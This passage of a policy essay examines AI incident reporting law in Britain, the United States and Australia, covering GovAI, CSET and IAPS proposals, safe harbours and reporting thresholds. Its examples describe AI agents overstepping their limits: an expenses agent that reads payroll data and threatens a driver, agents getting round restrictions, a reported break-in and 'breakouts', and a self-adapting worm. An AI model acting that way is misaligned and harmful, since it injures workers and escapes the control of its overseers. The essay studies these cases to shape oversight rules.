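Data protection law covers people rather than companies. An email to the café owner's landlord about her debt would therefore disclose her personal data if she trades in her own name, but might not if a limited company owes the money. American states have their own breach laws, but these usually cover listed items such as social security or bank account numbers, so a pay advance may fall outside them.

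Employers in Britain must also protect their employees' health, including mental health, safety and welfare at work as far as is reasonably practicable. For the wholesaler, this means pausing the agent, supporting the driver and making sure the threat can't happen again. A frightening email doesn't usually have to be reported to a safety regulator, because regulators generally require reports only of deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous events.

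Australia relies on the same kind of law for now. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes the government's earlier decision to apply existing rules on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety to AI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this to regulating drones with road rules. Her comparison fits reporting quite well, because the older duties arise when data is exposed or a worker is injured. They may not cover an agent's threat if the victim gives in quietly and no data is exposed. But they do apply to a small business that has never trained a model, and the new laws don't replace them. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws.

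### Proposals for wider duties

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published the most detailed list of reforms, Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief proposes extending compulsory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to it, rules on which data developers must keep, and plans to repair failures, with the lessons shared across the industry.

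The Hugging Face case shows why investigators' independence matters. Outside researchers could investigate only because OpenAI let them in. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An investigator with legal powers could have asked about the safeguards and the response.

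GovAI's reforms would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare breach. They would do less for the driver, because they are aimed at frontier developers. Matias and Zhang would use a different test for who has to report, according to their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's law. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to an agent's danger, and that its autonomy, its tools and where it works are better guides. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

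An agent that can read payroll records and send emails to staff without approval deserves attention by that test, even if its model is small. The developer may never hear of a threat, and reporting along the whole supply chain would also solve that problem. The wholesaler would report to the software firm, which would report to the developer or the regulator.

Fischer and Presta identify a gap in liability as well as in reporting. The main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Clayton holds that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, but courts have not yet settled whether it is legally responsible.

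CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends compulsory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for the rest, and an accessible channel for the public to report incidents. It also recommends that an independent agency investigate significant cases. The public channel may matter most for threats, since the person who receives a threatening message is often the only one who knows about it.

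### The case against, and the replies

Wider duties could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. At Anthropic's monitoring rates, the wholesaler's agent could get round a restriction up to 50 times a year. If 100,000 businesses each reported 50 such cases, the regulator would receive five million reports a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 250 full-time staff, and the regulator could easily miss a real threat to a driver among them.

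California's lawmakers aimed for a narrower duty. One stated aim of SB 53 is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. In an analysis, the California State Assembly describes the reporting mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

But the current thresholds are too high. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known breakout has clearly met the threshold for reporting in California, New York or Illinois. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but if this pattern continues, it will have few incidents to include.

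A law can set a lower reporting threshold for near-misses without requiring a full report on each one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident broadly, as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, but the definition isn't meant to be written into law unchanged. A law could require individual reports only for serious harm and for threats that reached a real person, and a quarterly count of everything else. If one in 10,000 cases in the example above involved such a threat, the regulator would have 500 reports to read instead of five million, and the counts would still show whether agents were getting round restrictions more often.

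Confidentiality is a second worry, because a good report may reveal a security weakness, a trade secret or a driver's pay advance. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and allows only anonymised totals to be published. That protects the people involved, but another business couldn't learn from totals that it should take payroll access away from its expenses agent. A regulator could send out a short warning that describes the faulty permission and leaves out the names.

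The hardest objection is that reporting could expose companies to liability. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

The penalty for failing to report can be too small to outweigh the incentive to stay silent. As a rough calculation, suppose California's attorney general has a one-in-five chance of discovering an incident that a large developer failed to report. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, silence costs the company at most $200,000 on average. If a candid report would add more than that to its expected legal bills, the company saves money by keeping quiet. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers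 to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the Medicare review also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. That could further discourage reporting in Australia, because a frank report could become evidence of the offence.

The usual proposal is to protect those who report. GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, combines such protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a company can't gain protection through a misleading report. The Medicare review recommends exploring protections for reports of incidents and near-misses, but the law firm Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement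 didn't address limits on how officials may use those reports.

Australia's Cyber Security Act of 2024 already offers a model. TechRepublic's *Australia Passes Groundbreaking Cyber Security Law* explains that a business can voluntarily report a cyber incident under a "limited use" rule, which restricts what the national coordinator may do with the information. The protection is partial because the coordinator can still use a report to support enforcement agencies.

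When an agent makes threats, limiting how the report can be used is better than granting immunity for the event. Immunity would let the wholesaler or its software firm escape the driver's claim by filing a report. If the law only limited the report's use, the driver's lawyer couldn't rely on the report, but could still ask a court for the log, the system prompt and the record of who gave the agent access to payroll.
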